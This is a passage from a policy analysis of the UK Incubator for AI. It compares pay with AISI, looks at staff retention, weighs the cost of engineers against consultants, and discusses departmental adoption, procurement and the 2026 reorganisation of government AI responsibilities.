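| Expected pay | £85,000–£145,000 | £85,000–£95,000, or up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates |
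| Contract | 24 months | Length not given |
| Security vetting | SC clearance | Basic checks, with a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check |
| Place of work | London, Bristol or Manchester | London, with other government offices possible in some cases |

AISI's full pay scale also runs to £145,000, but it expected to hire at Level 4, or perhaps Level 5, for this job, so a senior engineer might earn more at i.AI. AISI's selection process also includes an interview about research, while one of i.AI's interviews covers the take-home test.

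The difference in contracts is less clear. In the older cybersecurity advertisement, AISI asked for people who could stay for at least 24 months, whereas at i.AI 24 months is the length of the contract. AISI may still use fixed terms that it didn't mention.

AISI is a better option for many people from abroad. It can hire almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and not every post requires national security vetting. i.AI requires SC clearance for its engineering jobs, so the residence condition is harder to avoid.

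For a product engineer, i.AI is usually the better fit. The job involves working with users and getting software into councils and departments, and success depends partly on whether people use it. A safety researcher will probably prefer AISI, which offers early access to unreleased models, opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure". People who like building tests for AI systems could fit at either. Both units mention Inspect, an evaluation framework AISI developed, in their job advertisements.

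AISI also needs ordinary software engineers. In late 2025, it asked for good Python and production-quality code for a software engineer role on its Core Technology Team, and listed cybersecurity expertise only as an extra. AISI could still be an option for an engineer who cares about AI safety but has never done research.

Pensions are worth checking at both i.AI and AISI. In another 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer*, AISI kept Level 4 pay at £85,000 to £95,000 but raised the base salary to £47,355. This makes the employer's pension contribution about £900 a year higher than at Level 4 in i.AI's advertisement. i.AI may have updated its base salaries since its advertisement. AISI's terms may change too, because it has moved to the Cabinet Office since publishing them.

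### Where former staff go

Some former i.AI staff have gone to leading AI companies. The unit names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Poolside. It also lists the NHS, the Ministry of Justice and Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start companies. In September 2026, i.AI's *Careers* page included praise from James Lowe, now at Anthropic, and Oliver Normand, now at Entrepreneurs First.

i.AI chose these names and testimonials to attract applicants, so they show what is possible and not what usually happens. It doesn't say how many people went to each place. One person at each would be enough to make the list. Some may also have been able to get a job at an AI company before they joined, since i.AI looks for people with experience at that level.

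A former head of software engineering spent just over a year and a half at i.AI before joining NHS England, according to a conference talk quoted in Briefly's *Team dynamics after AI*, a source outside i.AI's own publicity. He had worked for start-ups and the Department for Education before i.AI, so he was already used to moving between the private and public sectors.

i.AI doesn't appear to publish retention figures, and its headcount can't replace them. The rise from 43 to 46 staff could mean that three people joined and nobody left, or that 20 joined and 17 left. Fixed terms make this more important. If all 60 staff had two-year contracts and left when they ended, i.AI would have to replace about 30 people a year just to stay the same size. The real number is probably lower, because some jobs have no stated end date and some people may get extensions, but i.AI hasn't said how often it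 extends contracts.

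## Does it show that a government can build its own AI expertise?

i.AI shows that a government can hire a small team able to build working AI tools. It is weaker evidence that such a team can change how the rest of government works, or that the state keeps the expertise once engineers' contracts end.

The International Growth Centre, a research centre that works with governments in developing countries, thinks other governments can learn from i.AI. In September 2026 it published a draft playbook on how to build a similar team. Alex de Ville put it together with four others, including Liam Wilkinson and Shahrukh Wani (Wani, 2026). Wilkinson was i.AI's head of AI incubation in 2025, so the playbook is partly an insider's account. In *How to build an AI team in government*, his summary of the draft, Wani says the playbook covers failures as well as successes, but he also calls i.AI a success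 and cites the planning-decision tool, which is still a prototype.

The argument for such units goes roughly like this:

1. Governments need people who can build AI systems and judge the ones that others sell them.
2. They can recruit these people by offering better pay, more freedom and political backing.
3. Government employees carry what they learn from one project to the next, whereas consultants leave with it.
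4. Governments should therefore build more such teams.

### Can government hire the right people?

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, surveyed public bodies for its 2024 report *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. Of those that responded, 70% saw skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Only 21% had an AI strategy, though another 61% planned to write one.

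Departments need some of these skills even if they only buy software. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) compares three government trials of Microsoft Copilot. Officials in the largest, with 20,000 users, reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions found a saving of 19 minutes, and the Department for Business and Trade found no conclusive evidence that productivity rose. Hill, who writes for the think tank Re:State, concludes that how a department introduces a tool matters. The trials may also have measured different things, since the time users think they saved isn't the same as extra work done. A department needs someone who can tell these explanations apart before it decides whether to keep paying for the tool.

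The No 10 Innovation Fellowship tries to recruit such people by setting aside the normal rules. Eoin Mulgrew runs it in 10DS, the Downing Street data science team. In *Rewiring the State*, a talk to AI engineers, Mulgrew (2026) described a bargain in which ministers would let a small central team work under different rules and the team would show what was possible.

Fellows have a mandate from Number 10 to go into departments, and unusual freedom to choose which problems to work on. They earn close to market pay, though less than Meta offers. The team recruits only from outside government and runs its own technical selection process, which about one in 130 applicants passes. Mulgrew says fellows have included people from AI labs, large technology companies and start-ups.

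The low success rate shows that many people want the job, but not how many good candidates turn it down or how long fellows stay. i.AI also had plenty of applicants in the year it barely grew. Mulgrew was also advertising, since he ended the talk by telling the audience that he was hiring.

The fellowship's record overlaps with i.AI's. Mulgrew calls i.AI "essentially a spin-out" of the programme and says that fellows made up most of its first technical team. Fellows also helped set up AISI's cybersecurity work, and a former fellow, Dan James, founded Justice AI, a team in the Ministry of Justice. This is a good result for a small scheme, but because these teams drew some of their early talent from the same programme, they aren't independent proof that the recruitment model works.

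The model may also be hard to extend to thousands of people. Giving another 1,000 engineers i.AI's Level 5 technical allowance would cost £47 million to £57 million a year before overheads. The government could afford that, but it would have to explain to its other specialists why they don't get the allowance. Mulgrew describes the fellowship as "a hack to get around the system" and wants the government to change its ordinary rules.

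### Does the knowledge stay?

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in their book *The Big Con* that outsourcing is expensive, creates conflicts of interest and drains public bodies of knowledge they need. Foreign Policy for America's *The Government Can 'Get It Right' on AI* (2023) applies this argument to AI in the United States, and warns that hiring consultancies could also strengthen Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because consultancies rely on those companies' systems.

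An in-house team only partly avoids this problem. i.AI can build Extract without a consultancy, but the tool runs on Google's Gemini model, as Mulgrew told his audience. The government's own engineers know how Extract works and could try to move it to another model, but they would still need to get that model from somewhere.

Wani claims that in-house teams let governments "compound knowledge across projects". That works only if people stay or document their work well, and i.AI's AI engineers have fixed-term contracts. Former staff who went to the NHS or the Ministry of Justice took their knowledge to another part of the public sector, so the state lost much less than if they had joined an AI company. Mulgrew says fellows have tended not to leave government, but gives no figures.

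i.AI has also kept knowledge by publishing it. Laura Gilbert, its first director, told a podcast by the consultancy EY that the unit built trust by sharing its code, evaluations and failures. For example, the Incubator for AI published five lessons from building and closing Redbox. Other teams can use a record like this after the engineers have gone, which they usually couldn't do with a consultancy's private notes.

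### Is an engineer cheaper than a consultant?

Wani says it is more cost-effective to hire good staff than consultancies, and gives a rough calculation in a footnote. He takes an i.AI engineer on £105,000 to £115,000, adds an employer pension contribution of 28.97%, and then adds 20% of the total for overheads. But i.AI pays the pension contribution only on the base salary, which is £58,040 for this job. Correcting the mistake makes Wani's case stronger:

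| Yearly cost of one engineer | Wani's calculation | With pension on base salary only |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | £105,000–£115,000 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| Employer pension contribution | £30,400–£33,300 | £16,800 |
| Overheads at 20% | £27,100–£29,700 | £24,400–£26,400 |
| Total | £163,000–£178,000 | £146,000–£158,000 |

Wani compares this with the cost of a consultant from a Big Four accounting and consulting firm. At £900 to £1,400 a day, 220 days cost £198,000 to £308,000. On the corrected figures, the engineer is at least £40,000 a year cheaper. Wani doesn't give a source for the day rates, and the 20% allowed for overheads looks low. Employers pay National Insurance, a payroll tax that would come to about £15,000 to £16,500 for this engineer. If the 20% includes this tax, less than £10,000 is left for equipment, office space, recruitment and management. If it doesn't, the engineer costs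 £161,000 to £175,000, still less than the cheapest consultant.

The comparison also assumes that the engineer has a full year of useful work. A department can stop paying a consultant when a project ends, but it has to pay an employee all year. At £900 a day, the engineer's corrected cost would buy 162 to 176 days of a consultant's time, so a department with less work than that would spend less by hiring the consultant. At £1,400 a day, the break-even point falls to between 104 and 113 days. This favours a shared central team, which can move an engineer to another department when a project ends.

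Turnover also matters. If an engineer at the top of the pay range spent about five months of a 24-month contract learning the job or waiting for access to data, the cost advantage over the cheapest consultant would disappear. Consultants lose time in the same way, though, and Wani's figures leave out both losses, as well as recruitment delays. Empty posts save on salaries, but i.AI's underspend in 2024–25 shows how much work they can leave undone.

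Some of the largest savings may come from engineers who notice that a contract is unnecessary. According to Mulgrew, the Cabinet Office was about to pay a law firm £1.5 million to analyse every UK statute. Instead, one of his engineers spent a couple of weeks with the government's own lawyers and built a tool to do it. Ten days of an engineer's time would cost about £7,000 at the corrected rate. That excludes the lawyers' time, the cost of running the model and later maintenance, but the gap is large enough to cover a lot of extra costs. Officials can also rerun the tool when the law changes to keep the analysis up to date. However, Mulgrew didn't report a test of whether the tool's analysis was as good as a law firm's.

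i.AI was confident about its own value much earlier. In the post dated July 2024, Bew wrote that its early work had already proved that building tools in-house was good value for money. Consult's first live test was still seven months away.

### What AISI's record adds

Wani's second example of state capacity is AISI, which he thinks also shows that governments can learn to do hard things. Mulgrew calls AISI a "massive win for the UK". AISI is good evidence that technical people will work for the state, since it has recruited researchers and built the Inspect evaluation framework. Harry Coppock, one of Number 10's early fellows, led the work on Inspect.

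AISI's success is much weaker evidence of whether i.AI can improve public services, because the two units face different obstacles. To test a model, AISI needs access to it, enough computing power and researchers who know what to look for. It can finish the test without any council changing how it works. i.AI can build a good tool and still fail if the records are poor, the department's security team rejects it or busy staff don't use it. Hundreds of planning authorities would have to adopt Extract, and each has its own records and habits. For the same reason, slow progress at i.AI wouldn't count against AISI.

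Green (2026) makes a similar distinction in *State capacity for AI*. He thinks AISI, the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and Britain's approach to regulation help give the country a credible claim to lead in AI governance. He treats whether the state has the skills to deliver as a separate and harder question.

People who worry about the risks of AI have another reason to want engineers in government, which is to help it prepare for advanced AI. *The AI Adoption Gap*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that the US government do this by hiring and keeping technical staff, partly by raising salaries. One reader, who could see the argument either way, objected that machine learning engineers are, on average, less keen on regulation and more in favour of fast AI development, so giving them more power might make things worse. The objection is more relevant to AISI, whose research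 can influence policy on advanced models, than to i.AI, where engineers work on projects such as digitising tree preservation orders.

### Do departments adopt what a central team builds?

Hill mainly criticises central teams for producing "pilotitis", a growing number of pilots that never affect a department's main work. Usually, he says, the central team chooses the problem, writes the business case and builds the tool. Giving everyone a chatbot instead may make staff's work easier without benefiting the department. Some officials also find their own tools. In a Re:State survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those sometimes used tools their department hadn't provided.

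Hill prefers technical teams that sit inside departments but get central funding, which grows as they show results. He compares AI to the electric motor. American factories could buy motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s, because they used them to turn the central shaft that steam engines had turned. The large gains came when managers put a motor in each machine and rearranged the factory floor. If AI is similar, the people choosing the tools need the authority to reorganise the work, and a central unit rarely has it.

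The US General Services Administration (GSA) gives federal agencies similar advice. Its *Organizing Managing AI* describes a central group that does AI work for other teams on request as perhaps the most common pitfall, and recommends putting the skills where people will use them. Accenture supported Re:State's research, and it sells technology services to governments, so it has an interest in how departments spend their AI budgets. But the same concern appears in the government's own review of the AI Exemplars, where GDS found that central support had less effect when spread across many projects.

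i.AI's record supports Hill in part. AI Engineer, the organisation behind the conference where Mulgrew spoke, notes that ThemeFinder, the code behind Consult, is still an incubation project and that i.AI discourages people from using it for anything critical. Minute has gone further, because other departments took it on. i.AI is helping the housing ministry with its version, which starts with council housing teams. A central team built the first tool, and departments with the right users adapted it. That is close to what Hill wants, although it started at the centre.

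Mulgrew agrees that a small team isn't enough. When someone in the audience asked how his approach would scale, he said it would take too long to change the whole system this way. He also warned that departments' data isn't easy to access, even with strong backing from ministers. Over the next year or two, he wants to work on tasks that many public bodies share, such as transcription and the large call centres for tax and benefits.

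Hill praises the fellowship as a small example of the approach he recommends. It is also run from the centre, but its fellows often work inside a department, sometimes for long periods. Justice AI similarly has engineers who work alongside prison staff. i.AI could do more of this without becoming a different kind of organisation.

### Would companies do it better?

In *Can AI Adoption Succeed Without Digital Infrastructure?*, Dacombe thinks i.AI should exist as a small experimental unit, but that the government should concentrate on connecting departments' data. Start-ups can build AI tutors and planning assistants, probably better and faster than officials can, but they can't make departments share data. Dacombe adds that state-built tools can distort the market, because start-ups no longer know where it is worth building.

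Dacombe's model is GOV.UK. In the early 2010s, GDS replaced 1,882 separate government websites with GOV.UK, which saved over £70 million a year in hosting. GDS could do this because it shared control of departments' IT spending with the Treasury. i.AI has had no similar control, except perhaps through Dowden's rule on AI funding, which may not have lasted.

Dacombe's view has considerable merit. Poor data stopped Medguard, and Redbox closed once commercial products did the same job. Wani, summarising the playbook, also says that data infrastructure can be the largest barrier to scaling. But the choice between tools and infrastructure isn't always clear. Extract is a tool that produces the kind of shared data Dacombe wants the state to provide.

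The government is now spending money to test the case for using companies. On 31 August 2026 it opened four competitions for British AI firms under a £100 million scheme, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The competitions cover NHS productivity, efficient computing, defence, and the security of AI agents. Small firms often lose public contracts because they lack cash or a track record, so the scheme can pay them upfront. The firms keep the intellectual property and can sell what they build to other customers.

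By December the scheme had grown to £180 million and awarded its first two contracts, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite will receive £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on British infrastructure for government use, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Neither contract is for a public-service tool like Consult or Extract, so the awards can't show whether companies would build such tools better. The NHS competition should allow a fairer comparison once it has results.

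A company that keeps its intellectual property has a reason to maintain its product and sell it widely, which i.AI's 60 or so staff can't do for every tool. But a second department may have to pay for the product again, whereas it can reuse i.AI's published code for free.

Government departments also find it hard to buy AI from companies. The government signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but Hill found none of the three on the main lists of approved suppliers through which departments buy technology. Officials can reach some of the models through cloud contracts, but their purchasing teams often aren't sure whether the rules allow it. By contrast, the US General Services Administration agreed deals that year that gave federal agencies ChatGPT and Claude for $1 a year each. Better purchasing rules would help, but departments would still need people who can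 compare the products and spot exaggerated claims. In-house engineers are useful for that even if companies build most of the tools.

### Separating AI staff from digital and data staff

The July 2026 reorganisation put Burnham's government under pressure almost immediately. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that ministers were pressed in the Lords, through an urgent question, to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science. *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions* (Wilson, 2026) called it a mistake to spread AI across four departments. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee that scrutinised DSIT, warned that the departments taking on its work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (*Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Civil Service World, 2026).

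The criticism most relevant to i.AI, made in Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), is that separating AI policy from digital and data policy could make good decisions harder. The government's answer, given by the Cabinet Office when it launched the AI Taskforce, is that AI now has a place at the very centre of government for the first time. That could help i.AI, which needs departments to cooperate. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found experts divided over the new government's technology policy. He also noted that Burnham had scrapped the planned digital ID. Dacombe, however, counts identity systems among the infrastructure that only the state can provide.

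It is too early to know whether the reorganisation has slowed i.AI down, but it has a drawback wherever the unit ended up. If i.AI went to the culture department with GDS, it still works beside the government's digital specialists but is in a different department from the people who set AI strategy. If it went to the Cabinet Office, it is closer to the prime minister but further from the staff who run the government's shared digital systems, and political backing won't fix practical problems such as poor council records.
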